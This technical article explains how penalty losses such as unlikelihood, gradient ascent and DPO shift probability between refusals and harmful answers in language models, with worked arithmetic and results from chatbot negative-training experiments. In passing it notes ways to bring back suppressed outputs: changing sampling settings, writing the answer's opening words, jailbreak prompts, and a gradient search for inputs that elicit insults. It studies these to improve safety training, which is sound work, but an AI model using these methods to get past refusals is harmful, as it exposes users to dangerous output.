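# Training language models against harmful completions with unlikelihood and other negative losses

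## Background: harmful completions, sampling and rare outputs

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question, it produces a completion, the text that follows. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Because models learn mostly from text on the web, they can produce harmful completions, such as abusive text, someone's private details, or working instructions for a crime. Developers use safety training to make these completions less likely.

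Much of this training uses only good examples. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals or other safe answers and train the model to produce those answers. Other methods also train on harmful answers, adding a penalty that lowers their probability. An early one is unlikelihood training, which researchers developed in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves. Because a model's probabilities add up to one, any probability that a penalty removes from one answer goes to others, some of which may be just as harmful. It is therefore an open question whether penalties reduce the total probability of harmful output, including rare outputs, or move it to other harmful text.

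### How a model assigns probability to text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that a token i with logit uᵢ gets

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ).

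The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "all" has probability 0.44, and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", then "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a full answer is the product of hundreds of such numbers, so any exact wording has a tiny probability, even when the answer is typical.

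An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives some probability even to tokens that make no sense in context, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes. Every possible completion therefore has a probability above zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) calls safety training "support-preserving" when outputs that were possible beforehand remain possible but become less probable. Training can make a harmful completion extremely rare but not impossible, so the practical question is how small its probability gets.

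Ordinary training, or likelihood training, raises the probability of a given text. The model predicts each token from the true tokens before it, and the loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss, which pushes the logit of the right token up and the logits of its competitors down. Developers use this loss first on large amounts of text (pretraining) and then on instructions with good responses. In a later stage, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, they use pairs of answers, one that people accepted and one that they rejected. The rejected answer can serve as a negative example.

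Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gives every token of a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text, and a higher perplexity means that the text is less likely under the model. Researchers measure perplexity on ordinary prose to check whether safety training has damaged a model, and on a harmful answer to see how improbable that answer has become. The second measurement covers only one wording of the answer, and even a 100-token answer with a low perplexity of 1.5 has a probability of about 2.5 in a billion billion. Safety depends on the total probability of all similar answers.

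### Greedy decoding and sampling

The model gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate rule, the decoding method, picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answer can differ each time.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters a great deal for safety tests. Suppose that a harmful prompt has only two possible answers, a refusal with probability 98% and a harmful answer with probability 2%, and that the first token decides between them. Under greedy decoding the model refuses every time, and would do so even if the split were 51 to 49. Under sampling it gives the harmful answer about once in 50 attempts, and has an 87% chance of giving it at least once in 100. A greedy test would also show no difference between a training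 method that cut the harmful answer's probability from 40% to 2% and one that cut it to one in a million.

Two common settings lie between these extremes. One is temperature, a number τ by which the program divides every logit before applying softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. In the two-answer prompt, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the probability of the harmful answer from 2% to about 0.04%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 12.5%.

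The other setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019). They attribute the incoherence of purely random sampling to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to derail a text. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p at 0.75, only "all" and "the" remain in the four-word example, at 0.57 and 0.43. For the two-answer prompt, a threshold of 0.95 keeps only the refusal, while 0.99 also keeps the harmful answer at its full 2%. Neither setting alters the model, so anyone who can run it with different settings can recover the outputs that the original settings suppressed.

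Greedy decoding is convenient for experiments because it is repeatable, but Jurafsky and Martin report that practitioners do not use it with large language models because it produces generic and repetitive text. Users cannot select it on some commercial models. For example, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k setting (top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens), according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A safety score measured with greedy decoding therefore describes the model under a setting that few users encounter.

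### Harmful mass and repeated sampling

The two-answer prompt is a simplification. Real prompts have an astronomical number of possible completions, and many of the harmful ones differ only in phrasing. The useful quantity is their total. For a prompt x, the harmful mass is

H(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every harmful completion y.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity as the probability that a judge classifies a random completion as harmful. In practice the judge is usually another trained model, and the value depends on its threshold for harm. Researchers can't compute the sum term by term, so they estimate it from samples.

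The total probability of harmful completions can be substantial even when each one is very unlikely. If a thousand differently worded harmful answers each have a probability of one in a million, together they give a harmful mass of one in a thousand. For safety purposes, the tail consists of completions so improbable, individually or together, that one or a few samples seldom include them.

Rare answers become likely events when enough people ask. If the harmful mass is p, one sample is harmless with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

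1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the harmful mass is 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 0.01% with a single sample, about 9.5% with 1,000 samples, about 63% with 10,000 and 99.995% with 100,000. At 10,000 samples the expected number of harmful answers is exactly one, but the chance of getting any is below 100% because some runs contain more than one and others none. By the same formula, a test that finds no harmful answers in 1,000 samples is still compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a harmful mass of up to 0.3%.

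Deployed models answer many different prompts, each with its own harmful mass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extend the formula to multiple prompts by multiplying the chances of a harmless answer to each, so the risk over n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They point out that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of prompts while deployed systems process billions a day, so a behaviour can be absent from every test and still appear after release. Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the largest probabilities, which a small test set may not include. Testers can also miss risk when they take only a few samples per prompt. Angell and colleagues found prompts on which harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 samples or more.

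### Where the removed probability goes

Refusal training lowers harmful mass indirectly. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version called "baked-in" safety. A classifier found the places in training conversations that called for a safe response, and the chatbot was trained with safe responses as the targets there. The loss contains no term for the unsafe reply. If the total probability of safe answers rises from 98% to 99%, the total for all other answers, including harmful ones, falls from 2% to 1%. But the loss raises the probability of particular refusals, and that probability can come from other refusals, leaving the harmful mass unchanged.

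Training on negative examples adds a term to the loss that penalizes unwanted text. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, worked with chatbots that contradicted themselves. They split their data into coherent and contradictory replies. They used the ordinary likelihood loss on the coherent replies to raise their probability, and the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token with probability p, on the contradictory replies to lower theirs.

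When a penalty makes a harmful completion less likely, the probability it removes can go to refusals and other safe answers, to harmful answers in different words, or to nonsense. Research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose particular knowledge, has clear examples of the last two. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove facts about fictitious people. One fact was that a certain author typically writes in English to reach a global audience. Training with negative preference optimisation, a penalty that weakens as the unwanted answer becomes less likely, reduced the score for the original answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English." Plain gradient ascent, which lowers the log probability of the unwanted text without weakening in this way, reduced another answer to the word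 "always" repeated over and over.

The tokens that gain probability can also change during training. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a "probability seesaw" under both methods. When a model has several likely next tokens, suppressing the top one first raises the runners-up, which may be just as sensitive. Further suppression lowers those too and spreads the probability over random tokens. When a single token dominates, its probability spreads over random tokens immediately. These experiments concern facts, and the results may differ for requests for dangerous help, not least because a model with some safety training has already learned to refuse.

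An invented example shows which of these outcomes count as progress. A model can respond to a prompt with a refusal, harmful answer A, or harmful answer B, which gives the same help in other words. Training uses A as a negative example and cuts its probability from 1.5% to 0.1%, which frees 1.4 percentage points for the other two responses.

| Where the 1.4 points go | Refusal | Answer A | Answer B | Nonsense | Harmful mass |
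|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 98.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | about 0% | 2.0% |
| To the refusal | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | about 0% | 0.6% |
| To answer B | 98.0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | about 0% | 2.0% |
| To nonsense | 98.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

Answer A becomes fifteen times less likely in every case, so a researcher who measures only A cannot tell where the freed probability went. If it moves to the refusal or to nonsense, the total probability of harmful answers falls, though nonsense makes the model less useful. If it moves to answer B, the total stays the same. If the freed probability spread over the other answers in proportion to their existing probabilities, more than 99% of it would go to the refusal. Real training updates need not be proportional, because all completions depend on the same weights, and a change that affects one answer also affects others that resemble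 it.

### On-policy and off-policy examples

Negative examples can be on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy example is text sampled from the current version of the model being trained. An off-policy example comes from any other source, such as a human writer, another model or an earlier version of the same model. One unlearning method from Li and colleagues penalises the model's own confident answers along with the original target. Its off-policy form samples those answers once, before training starts, while its on-policy form samples new ones periodically as the model changes.

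The source of an example affects how much a penalty can achieve. A harmful answer written by a person may be in a style that the model hardly ever produces. At a perplexity of 20, a 100-token answer has a probability of about 1 in 10¹³⁰, so removing all of it frees a negligible amount of probability for other answers. Penalizing such an example helps only if the effect spreads to harmful answers that the model does produce. On-policy examples, which are sampled from the model itself, come up in proportion to their probability, so the penalty falls mostly on the harmful answers the model is most likely to give. Fresh samples can also catch a rewording that has gained probability since the last round. However, when harmful answers have a total probability of 1 in 10,000, a developer needs 10,000 samples on average to find one.

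## Theory: how strong the penalty is and where the probability goes

The effect of training against a harmful answer depends on how strongly the loss penalises text that is already improbable, and on which other text gains the probability. For a single token, both follow from softmax arithmetic.

### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) developed the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* after measuring how much language models repeat themselves. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles with the ordinary likelihood loss and had it continue passages using greedy decoding. On average, 44% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

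Unlikelihood training penalises a list of unwanted tokens at each position. The penalty for a token with probability p is −log(1 − p), which is zero when p is zero and grows without limit as p approaches one. In the simplest version, the unwanted tokens are all those that have already appeared in the passage, except the correct next token. In a further stage, the model writes its own continuations and the loss penalises every token that belongs to a repeated phrase, so the negative examples are on-policy.

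The simple version cut duplicates from 44% to 28%. Another 1,500 updates that included the model's own continuations cut them to 6%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose from 25.6 to 26.7. Duplicates also fell under sampling, from 1.5% to 0.07% with a top-p threshold of 0.9. But repetition is a favourable target because the model produces so much of it. A model that already refuses most harmful requests seldom produces a harmful answer, and the loss acts very differently on rare tokens.

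### How hard each loss pushes

The gradient of a loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss changes as the logit rises. Training moves each logit against its gradient, by an amount proportional to a step size η. Let p be the probability of the penalised token, u its logit, and pⱼ and uⱼ the probability and logit of any other token j. Under softmax, raising u increases p at the rate p(1 − p), and raising uⱼ decreases p at the rate p·pⱼ.

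The unlikelihood loss changes with p at the rate 1/(1 − p). Multiplying the rates gives its gradients:

- on the penalised logit: p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p
- on every other logit: −p·pⱼ / (1 − p)

Gradient ascent minimises log p, which changes with p at the rate 1/p. Its gradients are therefore:

- on the penalised logit: p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p
- on every other logit: −p·pⱼ / p = −pⱼ

Both losses lower the penalised logit and raise all the others, but they differ greatly in strength when the token is rare.

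| Loss | Push on the penalised logit | At p = 0.06 | At p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | p | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 − p | 0.94 | 0.9999 |

The token becomes 600 times rarer between the two columns. The unlikelihood push weakens by the same factor, while the ascent push grows slightly. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent takes about 23 steps to reduce a token from 1% to 0.01%, and about 23 more to reduce it to one in a million. Unlikelihood takes about 50,000 steps for the first reduction and 5 million for the second. In practice, unlikelihood training stalls, and the token keeps a small probability that depends mainly on how long training lasted.

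Gradient ascent has the opposite problem. Log p has no lower limit, so the loss keeps pushing the token's probability down long after it is too low to matter, and each step also raises other logits. Negative preference optimisation lies between the two.

The table assumes that someone supplies the unwanted token at every step. If the developer samples from the model and penalises any harmful tokens that appear, a token with probability p appears in a fraction p of the samples and receives a push of 1 − p each time. The average push is p(1 − p), which for a rare token is almost exactly the unlikelihood push. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) similarly observe that when a model trains on its own samples, the expected reinforcement of a token from rewards is proportional to its current probability.

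The push behind that average is also uneven, since most samples contribute nothing and a rare one contributes a push at nearly full strength. With unlikelihood on sampled text, a rare completion is seldom sampled and is pushed only weakly when it is, so the average push is p², or one in a hundred million at p = 0.0001. A strong push on rare completions therefore needs both a loss whose push doesn't fade as p falls and a source of rare examples other than plain sampling.

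### Which tokens gain

For one penalised token, multiplying both ascent gradients by p/(1 − p) gives the unlikelihood gradients exactly, so the two losses differ in strength but not in direction. They move probability along the same path, but unlikelihood moves it more slowly as the token becomes rare.

The simplest guess is that the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion to what they already have. Suppose that the first token determines the whole answer, and that a hypothetical model that mostly refuses assigns 0.90 to a refusal, 0.06 to harmful answer A, 0.03 to harmful answer B and 0.01 to something else. Removing A and dividing the rest by 0.94 raises B to 0.032, so the total probability of harmful answers falls from 0.09 to 0.032. Now suppose that a model that mostly complies assigns 0.10 to a refusal, 0.50 to A and 0.40 to B. Removing A doubles the other two probabilities,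 so the total for harmful answers falls only from 0.90 to 0.80.

Under proportional sharing, harmful mass can never rise. If it starts at H and the penalised answer has probability p, it ends at (H − p)/(1 − p), which is below H as long as some safe answer exists. But proportional sharing would require every other logit to rise by the same amount, whereas the gradients above raise each one in proportion to its probability. The most probable alternative therefore grows by the largest factor. The table compares proportional sharing with gradient ascent on A, using a step size of 1 to keep the number of steps small.

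| | Refusal | A | B | Other | Harmful mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly refuses**, before | 90.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| A removed, rest shared proportionally | 95.7% | 0% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| One ascent step | 97.2% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Five ascent steps | 99.96% | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| **Mostly complies**, before | 10.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | – | 90.0% |
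| A removed, rest shared proportionally | 20.0% | 0% | 80.0% | – | 80.0% |
| One ascent step | 10.9% | 30.0% | 59.1% | – | 89.1% |
| Five ascent steps | 0.9% | 0.05% | 99.0% | – | 99.1% |

In the model that mostly refuses, answer B becomes a hundred times less likely even though the loss doesn't penalise it. In the model that mostly complies, five steps nearly eliminate both answer A and refusals, so the total probability of harmful answers ends higher than it began. The results differ under the same loss only because the most probable alternative to A is safe in the first model and harmful in the second.

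A short formula shows which tokens gain. After a small step, token j becomes more probable only if

pⱼ > Σ pₖ² − p(1 − p),

where the sum covers every token except the penalised one. The most probable alternative always passes this test, because the sum can't exceed its probability. In the model that mostly refuses, the threshold is 0.75, so only the refusal gains. In the model that mostly complies it starts below zero, so B and the refusal both gain at first. After one step B's growth has pushed the threshold to 0.15, above the refusal's 0.109, and from then on the refusal loses.

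### Adding a safe target

Developers rarely use a penalty alone. Welleck and colleagues combine theirs with the likelihood loss on the correct token, and their gradient for the combination shows how much this changes. A token that is neither the target nor the penalised one has its logit pushed by

−pⱼ · (1 − α·p / (1 − p)),

where α is the weight of the penalty. With α at 1 and p at 0.06, the bracket is 0.94, so the other logits fall almost as they would in ordinary training, and the target takes the freed probability. The others rise only when p is above 0.5.

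In the model that mostly complies, one step that trains toward the refusal and penalises answer A lowers harmful mass from 90% to 68%. The penalty alone lowered it only to 89%, while one step of refusal training alone lowers it to 70%, so most of the improvement comes from the refusal target. In this example, the penalty adds little to refusal training and is risky to use by itself.

The protection holds only where the safe target and the penalised token follow the same text, as they do at the first word of an answer. Once one answer has begun with "Sure" and the other with "Sorry", their later tokens follow different text, and the penalty acts there without a safe target beside it. Ren and Sutherland (2024) similarly explain in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the upward push on a good answer cancels the penalty's side effects when the two contexts are identical, but not when they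 are dissimilar.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland started from a puzzle in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers by widening the gap between a preferred and a rejected one. The rejected half of the loss is gradient ascent, with a weight that shrinks as the gap widens. During DPO the rejected answers became less probable, as intended, but so did the preferred answers, rewordings of both, and every other type of response that the two researchers tracked. The lost probability must have gone to responses they were not tracking.

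They traced this to softmax and called it the squeezing effect. For a simple classifier with a softmax output, they proved that a penalty always lowers the penalised class's probability and always raises that of the most probable alternative. They also found that fewer classes tend to gain when the initial distribution is more peaked. In the extreme case, the top class takes probability from all the others. The effect also tends to be stronger when the penalised class is less probable, because the p(1 − p) term in the threshold formula, which lets smaller alternatives pass the test, vanishes when p is tiny.

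Ren and Sutherland illustrate each case in a small experiment with a single update on 50 classes. When all the classes had a probability of about 0.02, penalising one spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then started from a distribution concentrated on classes 5 to 11. When they penalised class 11, the most probable, its probability went to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the improbable classes barely changed. When they instead penalised class 42, which had a probability of about 1 in 100,000, class 11 gained a lot and all the others fell, including the fairly probable classes 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes.

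Class 42 had almost no probability to lose, so class 11's gain came from the other classes. This happens because ascent raises each other logit j by ηpⱼ, however rare the penalised token is. Unlikelihood multiplies that rise by p/(1 − p), about 1 in 100,000 here, so it would move a negligible amount of probability from the other classes to class 11. Because this factor shrinks with p, unlikelihood is weak against tail tokens but also safe to apply to them.

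The effect also appeared in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs and recorded the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. Over eight passes through the data, the average log probability of the sequence of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, while the responses they tracked lost probability. The lost probability had gone to outputs that were already the most likely.

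The proposed correction is to fine-tune the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers before DPO, so that the penalty later falls on probable text. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69% of comparisons against those of a normally trained model with ChatGPT as the judge, and 60% with Claude. In safety training, this would mean first teaching the model to give the harmful answers. The correction also failed to stop preferred answers from losing probability in a later test on a 410-million-parameter model, where their log-probability fell by 12.2 with it and 11.9 without it.

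That test comes from Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, who propose weakening the penalty on answers that are already rare. They multiply the rejected answer's term in the loss by a gate,

g = σ(50 · (s − 0.10)),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and s is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. This mean is the inverse of perplexity, so the gate halves the penalty at a perplexity of 10. At a perplexity of 20 it leaves about 8% of the penalty, and for very improbable answers less than 1%. A second version of the gate looks at the answer's least probable tokens instead of the average.

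| Change in log probability, Pythia-410M | Standard DPO | Gated DPO (two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers | −11.9 | +1.2 and +1.3 |
| Unrelated answers | −27.6 | −1.4 and −3.9 |
| Rejected answers | −26.4 | about −7.3 for the milder change |

The gate protects preferred and unrelated answers, but it also makes the reduction in rejected answers much smaller. Rejected answers become about 1,500 times less likely with the gate (a fall of 7.3 log units), compared with about 300 billion times without it (26.4 log units). That trade-off is worthwhile for ordinary preferences, since an occasional slightly worse answer does no damage. It is less clearly worthwhile for harmful answers, because the gate nearly switches off the penalty once an answer is already unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi leave the trade-off between safety and helpfulness to future work.

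Other researchers have traced squeezing to the same source and tried other ways to reduce it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected answers whose loss is already small but whose gradient is still too large, and reduces that gradient. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Luo, Deng and colleagues reproduced squeezing with only three classes. They trained a classifier on class 0 for ten passes, then penalised class 1. Classes 1 and 2 both lost probability, and only class 0 gained.

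Luo and colleagues show mathematically that the penalty amplifies errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. They adapt sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each update at slightly shifted weights. For penalties, they reverse the usual shift, which slows the growth of the dominant class. In tests on GPT-2 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, preferred answers gained probability, rejected answers lost it more slowly, and the model's most confident answers stopped gaining it.

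### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the examples are on-policy. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training rewards the correct ones and penalises the wrong ones. Researchers worry that the model settles on one line of reasoning, and they measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

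Peng and colleagues show that the effect of penalising a token depends on its rank. Penalising the model's top choice can flatten the distribution, while penalising a lower-ranked token raises the top choice's probability more than any other token's. They tracked token probabilities while training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. Probability still concentrated on the top token when they trained only on penalties, but more slowly than when they trained on rewards.

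The method therefore strengthens the penalty only when the wrong token is currently the model's most likely one, and it spreads rewards over several plausible tokens. In a toy problem with six correct three-step solutions, GRPO converged on one of them. Adding a general bonus for variety preserved all six but lowered accuracy to 48%, because the bonus also rewarded dead ends. The method kept all six with 100% accuracy.

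Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, directly control where the probability goes. When an answer is wrong, their loss lowers the probability of the wrong token and raises that of the other tokens among the eight that a frozen copy of the original model ranked highest. They chose eight after checking 1,000 mathematics problems, where the original model's top token matched the reference solution 84% of the time and its top eight included the right token 97% of the time. The method improved accuracy on single attempts by up to 6% over a standard alternative and recovered 1.5% to 3.3% in pass@k. On a harmful prompt, a developer would have to remove any tokens that begin harmful answers from those eight, or the loss would make them more likely too.

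*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alternates GRPO with a phase that trains the model to imitate some of its own earlier solutions, favoring improbable ones. This raised pass@128 on one set of olympiad problems to 63.3, 10 points higher than GRPO. Favoring improbable answers in the same way during safety training could make rare harmful answers more likely again.

These remedies all treat concentration as damage, because a mathematics problem has many good solutions and training should preserve them. But concentration can help when a request is harmful. If the model's most probable response is a refusal, squeezing moves probability from rare harmful answers to the refusal, as in the invented model that mostly refuses. A correction that spreads probability more evenly would undo some of that benefit. Squeezing is dangerous when the model's most probable response is harmful, as it can be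 for a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals.

### From tokens to whole completions

The usual way to penalise a whole answer is to sum a penalty over its tokens, as Li and colleagues did with contradictory chatbot replies. The choice of loss then affects the direction of the training update as well as its strength, because the two losses weight the tokens differently.

Suppose a harmful answer opens with a token of probability 0.0001 and continues with 99 tokens that each have probability 0.9. This is plausible for a model that seldom starts to comply but writes fluently once it has started. Unlikelihood pushes each penalised logit down by p, so the opening token receives about one millionth of the total push. It would receive about 9% under gradient ascent, which pushes by 1 − p. Nearly all of unlikelihood's push therefore falls on later tokens, where the most probable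 alternatives are often other ways of continuing the harmful answer. Li and colleagues' general form of the loss has a separate weight for each token, which a developer could use to push harder on the opening.

The number of harmful completions is a larger obstacle. Suppose a prompt has a 1% probability of producing a harmful completion, divided evenly among a million completions. If training erases 1,000 of them and affects nothing else, it removes 0.1% of the harmful probability, which falls from 1% to 0.999%. An even division is the worst case, since a few common answers may hold much of the total, but no realistic training set can list every wording. Any reduction beyond the completions in the training set has to come from generalisation, in which penalising some completions also lowers the probability of others that training never included.

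The penalty generalises partly because completions share opening words. The probability of every completion that begins with a given token includes that token's probability as a factor. If half of the million harmful completions begin with "Sure", that token has a probability of at least 0.5%, and reducing it to a tenth of its value cuts the probability of those 500,000 completions by 90%. If that probability goes to refusals, harmful mass falls from 1% to about 0.55%, even if the training set contained only a few hundred answers that begin this way. The gain disappears if the probability moves to "Here's how". Making the first token less likely also gives no protection when a user can write the first words of the answer, because the model then starts after that token.

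The network's weights are the other source. Ren and Sutherland break down the effect of one small training step on some other piece of text into three factors:

change in log probability ≈ −η · A · K · G.

G is the gradient on the logits, as derived above for each loss. K measures how much a weight change that moves the logits for the training text also moves the logits for the other text. The penalty carries over to the other text when K is large and barely affects it when K is close to zero. A converts logit changes into changes in log probability, using the model's current probabilities.

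Their measurements show that some of the downward push on a rejected answer carries over to rewordings of it. During DPO the rejected answer lost probability fastest, and its rewordings lost probability faster than rewordings of the preferred answer, although training included neither set of rewordings. This is encouraging for safety, because a penalty that also affects rewordings can reduce the total probability of harmful completions far more than one that affects only the listed examples.

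However, the answers a model treats as similar may not be equally harmful. In the training stage before DPO, rewordings that kept an answer's format generally had higher probabilities than those that kept its meaning. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the model might attend more to format than to meaning. The models also treated all responses written by ChatGPT as closely related, regardless of content. A penalty on harmful answers in one style might therefore spread to harmless answers in that style and miss harmful answers in another. The experiments used small models and ordinary preference data, so they suggest this risk without establishing how likely it is.

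### What free logits leave out

Most of the arithmetic above treats logits as free, as if training could set each one separately for each prompt. In a real network the logits all depend on the same weights, and K describes that dependence. Softmax alone doesn't determine whether penalizing one set of instructions for making a weapon will also lower the probability of a paraphrase, a translation, or a harmless chemistry lesson. A preferred answer may not even gain probability from a loss that favours it, since answers with similar internal representations can lower each other's probability.

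The proofs by Ren and Sutherland and by Luo and colleagues also fix the features (the numbers that the network computes just before the logits) and update only the last layer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends the analysis to GRPO, also relies on a simplified model of the features. In full training the features change too, so K can drift, and a penalty may come to affect a given answer more or less than it did at first. Ren and Sutherland assume that these relative influences stay fairly stable, and support the assumption with experiments.

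*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse too many harmless requests, applies the same three factors only to the first token of the answer, because the full sequence is too complex to analyze. This suits the choice between refusing and complying, but it leaves out answers that start politely and turn harmful later, and answers that start to comply and then stop.

The strength of the penalty also depends on the optimiser. Adam and other widely used optimisers rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients. If unlikelihood were the only loss, this rescaling would partly offset the shrinking of its gradient at low probabilities, and rare tokens would be pushed down more than the formula implies. When developers mix in a likelihood loss on other text, the larger gradients from that text determine the rescaling, so the updates against rare tokens become small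 again.

The theory also doesn't predict how large squeezing will be. Mouiche and Bahi ran standard DPO with the same settings on several models. On one dataset, the log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.9 in Pythia-410M and 6.2 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 0.06 in a LLaMA model of the same size. On another dataset, it rose by 1.1 in the LLaMA model. All these models use softmax and were trained with the same loss, so the differences must come from their weights and the training data.

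## Experiments on chatbots and in pretraining

Researchers have had to measure how far a penalty's effect extends beyond the training texts. Some of the earliest measurements, from 2019, come from small chatbots that typically failed by producing insults rather than dangerous advice.

### Negative training

In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) used recurrent networks, which are older in design and much smaller than today's models. They trained one chatbot on each of three dialogue collections: support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, transcribed phone calls from the Switchboard corpus, and film subtitles from OpenSubtitles, which include many malicious lines.

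They concentrated on sampling. Under greedy decoding, these chatbots almost never produced a malicious sentence because they fell back on bland replies such as "I don't know", so a safety test would have found little to fix. Sampling made the replies more varied, and some were insults and threats.

To avoid waiting for insults to appear in samples, He and Glass wrote a list of malicious sentences and searched for inputs that would make the model assign each one a high probability. The search starts from a random input and changes one word at a time. At each position it uses the gradient to shortlist 100 replacement words, tries them all, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the malicious sentence. One input it found, a remark about Photoshop and Skype, made the model assign a high probability to the reply "you have no money".

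A sentence counts as a "hit" if the search finds an input after which the model gives it about the same probability per word as a genuine human reply. In the strict version, every word must reach this threshold, which is a probability of about 1 in 60 for the Ubuntu chatbot. In the looser version, only the average over the words must reach it.

A hit therefore doesn't measure how often the chatbot produces the sentence. A four-word insult with its end marker can pass the strict test with a total probability of about 1 in 745 million. But a five-token sentence fails if four of its tokens have probability 0.9 and the fifth has 0.016, even though it would appear about once in 100 samples.

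Training goes through the list one sentence at a time:

1. Search for an input that makes the sentence a hit.
2. If there is one, take a gradient ascent step against the sentence after that input.
3. Take an ordinary likelihood step on normal dialogue, so that the chatbot keeps its other abilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sentence is no longer a hit after that input.

He and Glass went through the list 20 times and searched for new inputs each time, because the model had changed. The stopping rule prevents gradient ascent from lowering a sentence's probability long after the sentence has become rare, but training may then leave that probability just below the threshold.

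To test whether the effect extends to sentences the model wasn't trained on, they wrote two lists of 500 sentences with none in common, one for training and one for testing. The lists are close in content. For example, "you are stupid" is on the training list and "you are so stupid" is on the test list. In some runs they also used a paraphrasing model to add up to 2,000 rewordings to the training list.

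| Share of sentences that are hits | Trained sentences | Unseen sentences | Perplexity on ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ubuntu** (strict bar), before | 16.4% | 12.6% | 59.5 |
| After negative training | 0% | 2.0% | 60.4 |
| With 2,000 paraphrases added | 0.04% | 0% | 62.1 |
| **Switchboard** (looser bar), before | 27.8% | 27.6% | 42.8 |
| After negative training | 3.8% | 13.4% | 42.9 |
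| With 2,000 paraphrases added | 1.3% | 2.6% | 43.5 |
| **OpenSubtitles** (strict bar), before | 40.7% | 36.6% | 70.8 |
| After negative training | 5.8% | 12.2% | 77.9 |
| With 2,000 paraphrases added | 4.8% | 6.0% | 74.1 |

In the Switchboard result, suppression carried over only partly to rewordings. Hits fell by 86% for sentences used in training and by 51% for unseen ones. Adding paraphrases widened the range of negative examples and brought the fall for unseen sentences to 91%, closing most of the gap.

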